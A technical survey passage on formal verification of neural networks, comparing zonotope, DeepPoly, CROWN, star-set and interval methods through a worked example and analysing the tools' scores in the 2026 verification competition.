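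Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 60 properties, each stating that brightening pixels of a handwritten digit cannot change the network's answer. Their largest fully connected network had nine layers of 200 neurons. On that network, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes, 43 with single zonotopes and 45 with sets of 64 zonotopes. With general polyhedra, the analysis took several days on even the smallest networks. Reluplex, given an hour per property, proved none of the 60 on the largest network, but it found some counterexamples, which AI2 was not built to do.

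Later that year, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced the cutting and wrapping with a single formula. Their system is called DeepZ. For an unstable neuron whose input z has the range [l, u], it sets

a = λ·z + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λ·l/2.

The first part, λ·z, is a scaled copy of the neuron's input, so the output keeps the input's dependence on all the earlier error terms. The rest, μ + μ·e_new, ranges from 0 to 2μ and covers the approximation error. The output therefore lies between two parallel lines, λ·z and λ·(z − l). The upper line is the one CROWN uses. The lower line has to be parallel to it because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

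Other slopes would also be sound. For a slope λ below u/(u − l), the area between the lines is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which shrinks as λ rises, while for a slope above u/(u − l) it is λ·(−l)·(u − l), which grows as λ rises. The area is therefore smallest at λ = u/(u − l), where it equals −l·u, twice the area of the triangle relaxation.

Both neurons in the example have symmetric ranges, so λ is 0.5 for each, and μ is 0.5 for neuron 1 and 0.75 for neuron 2:

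- a1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3
- a2 = 0.75 + e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.75·e4
- margin = 1.5 + a1 − a2 = 1.25 − 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3 − 0.75·e4

The e2 term cancels, and so does half of the e1 term. The remaining coefficients add up to 1.75, so the margin lies between −0.5 and 3.0. The true range is 0.5 to 2. A zonotope can't give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation over the same ranges, since its two lines enclose the triangle, but here it happens to give the same lower bound.

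Fast-Lin, the method that CROWN improved on, uses these same lines. On a small digit classifier, DeepZ proved the same share of properties as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times as fast. Its running time rose with ε, because a larger box makes more neurons unstable and each unstable neuron adds an error term. The largest network tested had 88,500 hidden neurons, and Singh and colleagues had trained it in a way that makes robustness proofs easier. DeepZ proved it robust on 97% of the digits at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average.

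### DeepPoly, or CROWN in another vocabulary

Much of the same group then dropped the parallel lines in DeepPoly, introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019). For each neuron, DeepPoly stores a numerical range and two linear inequalities, one lower and one upper, written in terms of earlier neurons. For an unstable ReLU, the upper inequality is CROWN's upper line, and the lower one is a ≥ 0 or a ≥ z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. DeepPoly then substitutes these inequalities backwards until they are written in terms of the inputs.

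DeepPoly is essentially the same method as CROWN and has the same computational complexity. For L layers of at most n neurons, DeepPoly needs on the order of n²·L steps per neuron, or n³·L² for the whole network. Lemesle and colleagues describe the two domains as mathematically equivalent. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of nnenum, a tool built on star sets, say they added bounds "similar to the DeepPoly method or the CROWN approach". The two methods differ in presentation, since DeepPoly's developers prove that each transfer rule is sound, while CROWN's developers derive a bound on a function.

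CROWN and DeepPoly follow different rules only when u equals |l|, where both lower lines leave the same area. CROWN takes the slope of 1 in that case, and DeepPoly takes 0. This happens in the example, because z1 has the range [−2, 2]. CROWN gets a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, while DeepPoly gets −1.5, which is worse than the plain zonotope's bound. Area is therefore only a rough guide to which line will give tighter bounds later in the network.

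DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower lines, although keeping both would give the full triangle. Singh and colleagues explain that this is because, with both lines, a weighted sum with p positive coefficients would have up to 2^p lower bounds, one for each combination of lines, and the number would grow again at the next layer.

A small example in the DeepPoly paper, with two hidden layers, shows why substitution is worth the extra computation. The two output scores have the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], so subtracting the ranges only shows that the difference is at least −1. Substituting back to the inputs shows that it is at least 1, which proves that the first score is always higher. The paper also proves robustness to image rotation by dividing the range of angles into small pieces and running DeepPoly on each.

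### Cutting the box

A lower bound of −0.5 does not prove the property, so PyRAT has to split the problem. It can split the input box, and it chooses which input to split by estimating how much each one affects the property. The zonotope already contains most of that information. In the expression for the margin, e1 has a coefficient of −0.5 and e2 does not appear, so PyRAT should split x1.

| Range of x1 | Range of z1 | Range of z2 | Lower bound on the margin |
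|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | −3 to 3 | −0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | −3 to 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | −1 to 3 | −1/6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | −1 to 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 0.1 |

After one cut, the analysis proves the left half but narrowly fails on the right. Cutting the right half at 0.5 completes the proof with three boxes. Plain interval arithmetic could prove the same property with a grid of 100 squares.

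Cutting an input shrinks its error term. It also narrows the neurons' ranges, which reduces the error that each ReLU adds. In the last row, neuron 2 has become stable and adds no error. The choice of input also matters. If PyRAT cut x2 at 0 instead, neither half would pass, with lower bounds of about −0.17 and −0.23.

### The shapes PyRAT uses

PyRAT can run several domains at once and combine their results. It always includes boxes because they are quick to compute and correct a weakness of zonotopes, which can include negative values in a ReLU's output range even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. In the example, the zonotope for a2 ranges from −1.5 to 3, while the box gives the exact range, 0 to 3. PyRAT keeps the intersection.

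PyRAT also rewrites the network before the analysis. When a property compares two output scores, PyRAT adds a final layer that computes their difference, so that shared error terms cancel before it computes the range. Lemesle and colleagues give the example of the scores 3·e0 + 2·e1 − 2 and e0 + 2·e1. Their separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so they don't show which score is larger. The difference is 2·e0 − 2, which is never positive, so the first score never exceeds the second. Another rewrite replaces the maximum of two values with max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), which uses one ReLU instead of the three used by an earlier tool.

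**Fewer error terms.** Every unstable neuron adds an error term, and every later layer has to carry it along. PyRAT can therefore merge terms once their number passes a limit. The result stays sound but loses some of the connections between neurons. Suppose we get rid of e2 in the example by folding its part of a1 into e3 and its part of a2 into e4:

- a1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + e3
- a2 = 0.75 + e1 + 1.25·e4

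The two contributions of x2 no longer cancel, and the lower bound on the margin drops from −0.5 to −1.5. The user can choose which terms to merge, and how many, to suit the network.

PyRAT can attach linear inequalities to a zonotope, which makes it a constrained zonotope. For each unstable ReLU, it adds a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, which cut the parallelogram down to the triangle. On the right half of the example, this raises the lower bound from −1/6 to exactly 0, which is not quite enough for a proof.

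Finding the range of a constrained zonotope is harder than adding up coefficients, because the verifier must minimise subject to all the inequalities. PyRAT does this by tuning multipliers with gradient ascent, much as β-CROWN does. Lemesle and colleagues preferred this method to an ordinary solver partly because solvers scale badly on this problem and their rounding errors can make a bound unsound.

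**Hybrid zonotopes** add error terms that can only be −1 or 1, which act as switches. One switch per ReLU is enough for a hybrid zonotope to describe a whole ReLU network exactly, and its size grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. But to find the lowest margin, PyRAT has to pass a mixed-integer program to an outside solver, which still has to do all the difficult case analysis.

PyRAT can also split on neurons, which makes it complete for ReLU networks. To choose a neuron, it multiplies the coefficient of each neuron's error term in the output by the estimated effect of fixing that neuron's state. The coefficients in the example, 0.5 for neuron 1 and 0.75 for neuron 2, correctly indicate that neuron 2 is the better first split. The estimate leaves out how fixing one neuron affects the others, which Lemesle and colleagues list as something to improve.

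### Where input splits work and where they fail

Lemesle and colleagues compared these options on three sets of competition problems. The first consists of 60 properties of networks that approximate controllers, with four inputs. The second is the 186 collision-avoidance properties, with five inputs. The third is 100 robustness questions about a CIFAR-100 classifier, with 3,072 inputs. The time limits were 60, 116 and 100 seconds. The table gives the number of properties proved:

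| Method | Controllers (60) | Collision avoidance (186) | CIFAR-100 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, no splits | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes, no splits | 10 | 42 | 8 |
| Zonotopes, input splits | 58 | 133 | did not run |
| Constrained zonotopes, input splits | 58 | 138 | 8 |
| Constrained zonotopes, activation splits | 19 | 83 | 32 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 11 | 22 | 0 |

Splitting the inputs resolves nearly all of the first two sets. The two controller properties it didn't prove were false, and on the collision-avoidance networks the constrained version left only one instance undecided. Input splitting suits these networks because they have few inputs and many unstable neurons (up to 500 in the controllers).

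On CIFAR-100, the input splits ran for more than two hours in total and proved nothing beyond the eight properties that needed no split. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a neuron in the first layer depends equally on all 3,072 inputs. Halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by one part in 6,144, or 0.016%. To halve the neuron's range, the verifier would have to halve every input's range, which makes 2^3072 boxes. An activation split avoids this because it cuts along a weighted sum of many inputs.

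Whether input splitting is an option depends on how many inputs vary, not on the size of the network. Ladner and colleagues list a set of image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Input splitting remains an option for such networks, although each analysis takes longer.

More precise shapes don't always save time. On a network with 75 hidden neurons that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms, the hardest of four properties with input splits took 10,113 analyses using plain zonotopes and 2,967 using constrained ones. But each analysis took about 0.006 seconds with plain zonotopes and 0.03 with constrained ones, so the four properties took 95 seconds in total with plain zonotopes and 140 with constrained ones. On the collision-avoidance networks, where proofs are longer, constrained zonotopes were faster overall and proved five more properties. Hybrid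 zonotopes took only 6 seconds for all four mooring properties but did much worse on all larger networks.

Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that PyRAT's 32 proofs on CIFAR-100 are a weak result, which they attribute to the speed of each analysis and the way PyRAT chooses neurons. PyRAT ran on a GPU in that experiment and in the 2026 competition, where it came third. Its safe rounding works only on a CPU, so GPU runs go without it.

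### Applications and properties that relate several inputs

The mooring network came from a collaboration with the engineering company Technip Energies. Another collaboration, with Airbus, applied PyRAT to a version of the collision-avoidance networks that calculates mostly in 8-bit integers. This required a new transfer rule for converting fractions to whole numbers. Airbus used the results to design a hybrid system that relies on the network only where PyRAT has verified it.

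Zonotopes suit questions that involve more than one input or network, because copies of a network can share error terms. If two copies of the example network receive inputs that differ by at most 0.1 each, their z2 values differ by at most 0.3. Intervals give only a separate range of about [−3, 3] for each copy, which allows a difference of more than 6. PyRAT's developers say this ability to relate copies is why the tool supports such questions in the 2026 property format. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes for global robustness, a property that doesn't depend on one chosen input.

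### CORA, star sets and groups of neurons

CORA, a MATLAB tool from the Technical University of Munich, also uses zonotopes, but it is designed around the GPU and passes many zonotopes through the network in one batch. It splits inputs and neurons at the same time. It can also analyse a network that controls a physical system over time, and it can train networks to be robust.

For the competition, CORA's developers added a procedure that repeatedly encloses the set of inputs that might still be unsafe. A simple version proves the example without any split. The margin is 1.25 − 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3 − 0.75·e4. Even with e3 and e4 at their worst values, this can fall to 0 only if e1 is at least 0. Any counterexample must therefore have x1 ≥ 0, which rules out the left half of the box. A second zonotope, computed for the right half, leaves only x1 ≥ 0.8. A third, computed for that remaining strip,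 gives a lower bound of about 0.32 on the margin, which completes the proof. This approach is similar to the relaxed clipping added to α,β-CROWN in 2025.

nnenum, from Stony Brook University, and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, use star sets. A star set is a centre plus weighted directions, like a zonotope, but the weights have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This makes it possible to treat a ReLU exactly. The verifier cuts the star at z = 0 and keeps both pieces, which are again stars. In the example this produces the four cases of the original table. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2^k stars, so both tools also have an approximate step that keeps one star and adds the triangle's inequalities.

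PyRAT's constrained zonotopes describe much the same sets as star sets, but star-set tools find ranges with linear programs, while PyRAT adjusts multipliers. NNV first searches for a counterexample by sampling, then runs approximate analyses of increasing precision, and runs the exact analysis only if those fail. The exact analysis can also return the complete set of inputs that violate a property. For networks too large for these methods, NNV has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

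The convex relaxation barrier limits all shapes that enclose one neuron at a time. Multi-neuron relaxations avoid this limit by enclosing several ReLUs together. PRIMA, which Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues published in 2022, takes small overlapping groups of neurons and computes inequalities that link their inputs and outputs. It uses an approximate shape because the exact one soon takes too much computation as a group grows. In the example, a joint shape for the two neurons includes the cutting plane a2 ≤ a1 + 1, which is enough for a proof without splits. MN-BaB adds relaxations of this kind to DeepPoly's bounds.

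### What precision costs

The table compares the shapes on the whole input box of the example, where the true minimum is 0.5.

| Shape | Main cost | Lower bound in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Box | about two runs of the network | −1.5 |
| Zonotope | at least d·m per operation, for d values and m error terms | −0.5 |
| One lower and one upper line | about n²·L per neuron | −1.5 (DeepPoly), −0.5 (CROWN) |
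| Star set or constrained zonotope with triangles | an optimisation problem for each range | −0.5 |
| Exact star sets | up to 2^k stars | 0.5 |
| Hybrid zonotope | a mixed-integer program | 0.5 |

The gap between zonotopes and linear bounds is smaller than it looks in the table. Multiplying a zonotope with m error terms by an n-by-n weight matrix takes n²·m steps, and m can grow by n at every layer, so in the worst case the total over L layers also grows as n³·L². Zonotopes have an advantage when few neurons are unstable, because stable neurons add no error terms. They also need only one forward pass for all the neurons, while linear bounds need a backward pass for each hidden neuron. However, the lower slope of linear bounds can be chosen freely, which lets α-CROWN tune it.

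The analysis can gain precision from either a better shape or smaller input boxes. Without splits, zonotopes proved 4 collision-avoidance properties and constrained zonotopes proved 42. Plain zonotopes with input splits proved 133, so splitting helped more than the better shape on these networks, which have few inputs. With 3,072 inputs, input splitting isn't an option, and the precision has to come from the shape or from activation splits.

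### What interval analysis can and cannot certify

Whether boxes are precise enough for proofs depends on how the network computes its function. For example, a network that calculates max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x + 1) for x between −1 and 1 always outputs 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic is exact for a network that computes the same function by simply outputting the constant 0.

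Baader, Mirman and Vechev turned this into a general theorem in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020). For every continuous function on a bounded region and every error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds, on any box in the region, are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum. So if a classifier exists that is robust with some margin, there is also a network whose robustness can be proved with intervals, the simplest domain. The theorem doesn't establish how large that network must be in practice or whether training will find it.

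A year later, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis can't prove. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, in which the network is chosen to suit a given function and permitted error, because here the network is given and the specification is chosen to defeat the analysis.

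The 2021 paper has a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. If points are 2 apart and the robustness radius is below 1, the regions around the points never touch. Yet for any such radius, there is a set of these points that no network of this type can classify with a robustness proof from interval analysis. The number of points needed grows at most in proportion to 1 divided by the radius.

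Training can make a network much easier to verify. Lemesle and colleagues report on image classifiers whose developers used abstract interpretation during training. The models took images of 224 by 224 pixels and reached 95% accuracy, and PyRAT proved them robust to small perturbations on more than 90% of the test images. Splitting the inputs would have been infeasible with about 50,000 pixels per image.

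The simplicity of boxes also helps when each arithmetic step takes a lot of computation. *Azkaban* (2026) runs interval analysis inside a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic protocol that lets a network's owner convince others that the network is robust without revealing its weights. It handles convolutional networks, and it produces proofs of a related fairness property up to 100 times faster than the best earlier system.

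## The 2026 competition: the same problems given to every tool

Most of the results so far come from the tools' developers, who chose the test problems, the time limits and the tools to compare against. In the yearly competition, the organisers run every tool themselves, on the same problems and on machines of equal cost.

### Rules and scoring

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The organisers ranked the tools on a regular track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Both teams and outsiders can propose benchmarks, and a benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams with tools vote for it. Six benchmarks with 245 instances got fewer votes and formed a separate extended track. The organisers ask proposers for a program that generates instances from a random seed, so the final instances can differ from the ones the developers practised on.

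Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU but fewer cores. Ten tools ran on the machine with an A10G GPU and 32 cores. The other three, nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple, ran without a GPU.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect answer, and gets nothing if it gives no answer. Speed doesn't matter as long as the tool finishes in time. The organisers then divide each tool's points by those of the best tool on the benchmark and multiply by 100, counting negative totals as 0. A tool that came first on all 24 benchmarks would score 2,400.

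This scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has. Each of the 18 VGG-16 instances is therefore worth 5.6 points in the final score, while each of the 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers is worth 0.09.

### The ranking in 2025 and 2026

| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 (98%) | 2344.0 (98%) |
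| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2278.6 (95%) |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 (77%) | 1813.6 (76%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 (89%) | 1725.5 (72%) |
| NNV | 796.4 (50%) | 1149.5 (48%) |
| CORA | 987.2 (62%) | 1055.5 (44%) |

Vibecheck is a new tool that its developers built with an AI coding assistant. Ranked behind it, PyRAT and NeuralSAT swapped places. The 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues lists the same commit (exact version of the source code) for NeuralSAT as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. If both listings are right, NeuralSAT fell in the ranking without any change to its code.

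The fall came from the 16 benchmarks that were already in the regular track, some of them in updated versions. On these, NeuralSAT dropped from 1,430 points to 1,300, while PyRAT rose from 1,228 to 1,427. NeuralSAT still outscored PyRAT on the eight benchmarks that were new to the track, by 425 points to 386.

NeuralSAT's largest loss was on the sentence classifiers, where it fell from 99 points to 0 after penalties. Without the penalties it would have earned 89 points there and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT. PyRAT's largest gain was on NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems, where it rose from 21 points to 84. PyRAT had a new version and had also moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU. The order of third and fourth place in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

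### Seven benchmarks, explained by method

The table gives the number of instances each tool solved, with the number of proofs in brackets. The rest are counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 186 (139) | 183 (139) | 186 (139) |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 160 (127) | 137 (104) | 119 (88) |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 200 | 177 (139) | 136 (100) | 110 (75) |
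| Encoded 3-SAT formulas (SAT ReLU) | 100 | 100 (50) | 100 (50) | 89 (39) |
| Networks in computer systems (NN4Sys) | 194 | 194 (194) | 121 (121) | 163 (163) |
| Power grids (ML4ACOPF) | 69 | 68 (62) | 48 (45) | 40 (34) |
| Lyapunov stability | 80 | 80 (68) | no result listed | 8 (0) |

**Collision avoidance.** The networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input box into smaller boxes works well, and all three tools can do it. Each tool proved all 139 true properties, and NeuralSAT lost points only because it missed three counterexamples. The running times differed more than the scores. On the first 45 instances, PyRAT took 1 to 3 seconds, while NeuralSAT nearly always took 11 to 14. NeuralSAT's times hardly vary with difficulty, which suggests a fixed first stage of about ten seconds, probably the attacks it runs before attempting a proof.

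CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet images have thousands of pixel values, so splitting the input is useless and the tools have to split neurons. The proposers also removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust, so each remaining proof needs at least tuned slopes, and usually splits as well. All three tools found nearly the same number of counterexamples (33, 33 and 31 on CIFAR-100), so the gap between them comes almost entirely from how many images they proved robust.

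The results depend heavily on how many cases a tool can bound within the 100-second limit. NeuralSAT gets its bounds from the same library as α,β-CROWN, so its deficit must come from elsewhere in the program, such as its lack of cutting planes or its use of the GPU. PyRAT's developers had already attributed its weak CIFAR-100 results to the speed of each analysis and the way it chooses neurons. On Tiny ImageNet, both tools finished some proofs after more than 90 seconds, so a longer limit would probably have let them finish more.

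**Encoded 3-SAT formulas.** This benchmark seems well suited to NeuralSAT, whose search loop comes from SAT solving. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN both solved all 100 instances. The formulas are too easy to show whether learned clauses help. They have at most 100 variables, and SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 31 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. PyRAT found every counterexample but missed 11 proofs. Up to 100 inputs is a lot to split on, and PyRAT's bounds may be too loose for it to finish quickly by splitting neurons.

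**Networks in computer systems.** These networks predict, for example, where a record sits in a database. Every property that any tool settled is true, so attacks settled none of them. Some properties consist of many pairs of input and output intervals, and a tool has to prove every pair, which favours tools that analyse many boxes at once. PyRAT proved 40 of the 194 instances in 2025 and 163 in 2026. α,β-CROWN stayed at 194 and NeuralSAT rose only from 120 to 121, so the benchmark had not become much easier. PyRAT most likely improved because it can batch its analyses on a GPU, though its new version may also have helped.

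**Power grids.** A network predicts how to run a power grid, and extra layers compute how far the prediction violates physical limits. Those layers contain sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids. α,β-CROWN can split these functions with its GenBaB component. NeuralSAT's clauses describe whether a ReLU is active, but a sine has no such state. PyRAT can enclose these functions in a zonotope, but it can split only ReLUs. NeuralSAT and PyRAT can therefore bound the extra layers but have fewer ways to improve a bound that is too weak.

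No tool proved any property in another benchmark, on traffic signs. Its networks restrict weights or activations to −1 and 1, and their activation function is a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one.

**Lyapunov stability.** The verifier must check whether a controller steers a simulated quadrotor drone back towards a stable state. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a value that should fall over time, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. Each instance covers the ring of states where this value lies between two limits. Because the ring is not a box, the verifier also has to recognise which parts of each box it checks lie outside the ring.

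The problems have only six inputs, which should suit PyRAT, but the time limit averages less than half a minute per instance. PyRAT found 8 counterexamples and proved nothing. In the clipping experiments by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN went through millions of subproblems on a similar benchmark, even with its best method. Clipping also uses the output conditions to discard parts of a box. Vibecheck matched α,β-CROWN's result of 80, so a tool doesn't need α,β-CROWN's code to handle these problems.

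### VGG-16 and vision transformers

Two benchmarks test how far the tools scale, one by the number of parameters and the other by the type of layer. On both benchmarks, every answer that counted was a proof.

| Tool | VGG-16 (18 instances) | Vision transformers (200 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 18 | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 16 | 111 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 63 |
| n2v | no result listed | 20 |
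| ACT | no result listed | 200 |

VGG-16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties allow changes to as little as a single pixel or as much as all 150,528 input values. Fifteen of the 18 instances were easy for all four tools with results, taking α,β-CROWN 9 to 26 seconds each and the others about 35 to 63. The remaining three took α,β-CROWN over 1,000 seconds each, and Vibecheck proved one of them in about the same time. The scores therefore differ only because of these three instances, which were close to the time limit.

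The two vision transformers are much smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their proposers replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is easier to bound. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The perturbations are also small, changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its full range. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 instances unresolved, probably because its bounds on attention layers are loose.

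ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 instances as proved. It took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on each, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 100 seconds. Nobody has found a counterexample, so all of ACT's answers count as correct under the rules. However, the proposers had removed the images on which attacks succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools.

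ACT's result also lowered the other tools' scores. α,β-CROWN got 61.5 points for its 123 proofs but would have got 100 without ACT in the comparison. The order of the top four would have stayed the same.

NeuralSAT and PyRAT proved similar totals, 63 and 70, but neither tool was consistently better on the transformers. NeuralSAT proved 44 of the first hundred instances and PyRAT proved 23. Of the second hundred, which appear to belong to the other transformer, NeuralSAT proved 19 and PyRAT proved 47.

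### How much splitting adds

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic verifier called SuperSimple. It runs a projected gradient descent attack, then tries plain CROWN bounds, then tunes the slopes with α-CROWN. If the bound is still negative, it returns "unknown" without splitting the problem into subproblems.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but it produced only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. An ordinary attack is enough to disprove most false properties, but proving most true ones takes more than a single round of bounds.

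| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Distorted handwritten digits | 53 | 64 |
| Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| Collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| Aircraft taxiing controllers | 14 | 59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 139 |

The two zeros exaggerate the effect of splitting, because the proposers had left out the images that plain CROWN can prove robust, and SuperSimple ran without a GPU. In LeCates and Wu's tests on CPUs, SuperSimple's bounding library averaged 137 seconds for the smaller CIFAR-100 classifier, which is over the competition's 100-second limit.

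The sentence classifiers make a fairer comparison. They have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, so a lack of computing power is very unlikely to have limited SuperSimple. α,β-CROWN still proved 2.6 times as many properties. Splits don't explain all of the difference, since α,β-CROWN can also call a mixed-integer solver on small networks, but such a solver also divides the problem into cases.

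SuperSimple missed only one proof on the malware classifiers. Kaulen entered it partly to expose benchmarks like this one, which are too easy to separate good tools from basic ones. There are other signs that parts of the competition have become easy. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and nine tools solved all 60 instances of the taxiing controllers.

### Networks trained for robustness, and still hard to verify

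α,β-CROWN left 209 instances of the regular track unsolved. Of these, 190 belong to just five benchmarks, all of them about image classifiers: the vision transformers, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, a set of fully connected networks from the CORA team, and a new benchmark called Challenging Certified Training.

Certified training makes robustness easier to prove by including guaranteed bounds in the training objective. Kaulen trained the six image classifiers from the first section this way. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions about these classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question.

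These timeouts make it hard to compare the networks themselves. Two of them classify CIFAR-10 images and have to withstand changes of up to 2/255. They differ mainly in width:

| Network | Correct on ordinary images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The verifier proved a higher percentage of images robust for the standard network. But if every image on which it timed out were also robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The verifier therefore can't determine which network is more robust, so progress in training now depends partly on better verification.

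For the competition, Kaulen took ten instances from each network. Of each ten, α,β-CROWN had previously solved four in less than 100 seconds and three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other three. The time limit was now about six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as each of the two leaders, but did not prove any instance robust.

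The instances were chosen by α,β-CROWN's running time, which could have put it at a disadvantage because it had already failed on 18 of the 60. A tool with different strengths might have overtaken it, but none did.

### What the scores leave out

Developers may supply separate settings for each benchmark. When Duong and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN without these settings, it solved far fewer instances. The competition therefore measures how well tools perform when their developers tune them, and someone with an unfamiliar network may get a different ranking. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

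Equal rental cost is a reasonable rule for hardware, but it favours methods that suit the machines on offer. A search that runs one step after another gains little from a GPU, and a team can't trade the GPU for fewer but much faster cores. PyRAT's rise on NN4Sys suggests that the choice of machine may matter a lot, even for one tool, though PyRAT also lost its safe rounding when it changed machines.

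At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks came from teams that also entered a tool, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. Teams naturally propose problems they have worked on. About half of α,β-CROWN's 530-point lead over PyRAT comes from its own team's seven benchmarks. It would have won without them, because it scored the full 100 points on each of the other 17. It lost points only on three of its own team's benchmarks.

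A tool scores nothing on a benchmark it doesn't enter, so supporting more kinds of network can raise its total. Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. It entered 11 benchmarks and came seventh with 1000.5 points. PyRAT scored 995.4 on the same 11. Bright's overall rank is therefore a poor guide if you only need to verify those types of network.

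The total also doesn't show whether two tools solve the same instances. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, measured how many extra instances each of several earlier verifiers adds to a group. It found that the top verifiers complement one another more than any one dominates. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and another tool, PeregriNN, were both competitive on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other missed.

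Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound, as in 2025. This describes the leading programs but does little to rank the three approaches, because the tools mix methods. NeuralSAT uses α,β-CROWN's bounding library, PyRAT tunes multipliers by gradient ascent, and Vibecheck combines linear bounds with zonotopes, star sets and a mixed-integer solver. When one of these tools wins a benchmark, we can't tell from the score which component was responsible.

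The extended track includes 50 questions about collision-avoidance networks in the new property format, which can relate several networks to one another. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38. PyRAT was well behind Vibecheck on most hard benchmarks. Its slight lead here may be due to its zonotopes, which can share error terms between networks. NeuralSAT entered only the regular track.

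### How large the verified networks are

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as these networks from the regular track show:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
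| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |

Many of the tools solved all 32 instances on the lattice networks, the largest of which have 67 million parameters. But these networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. The vision transformers are nearly a thousand times smaller but much harder to verify. Current verifiers can prove some properties of a network with over a hundred million parameters, but can't reliably do so for a transformer with under a hundred thousand.

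Large language models are transformers, and those with published sizes run to hundreds of billions of parameters, millions of times as many as the transformers in the competition. The benchmark on sentence classifiers uses a language model, but only to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. The tools verify the small classifier that reads the list, which has about 4,000 parameters. The proof covers a box of such lists, but not the language model that produced them.

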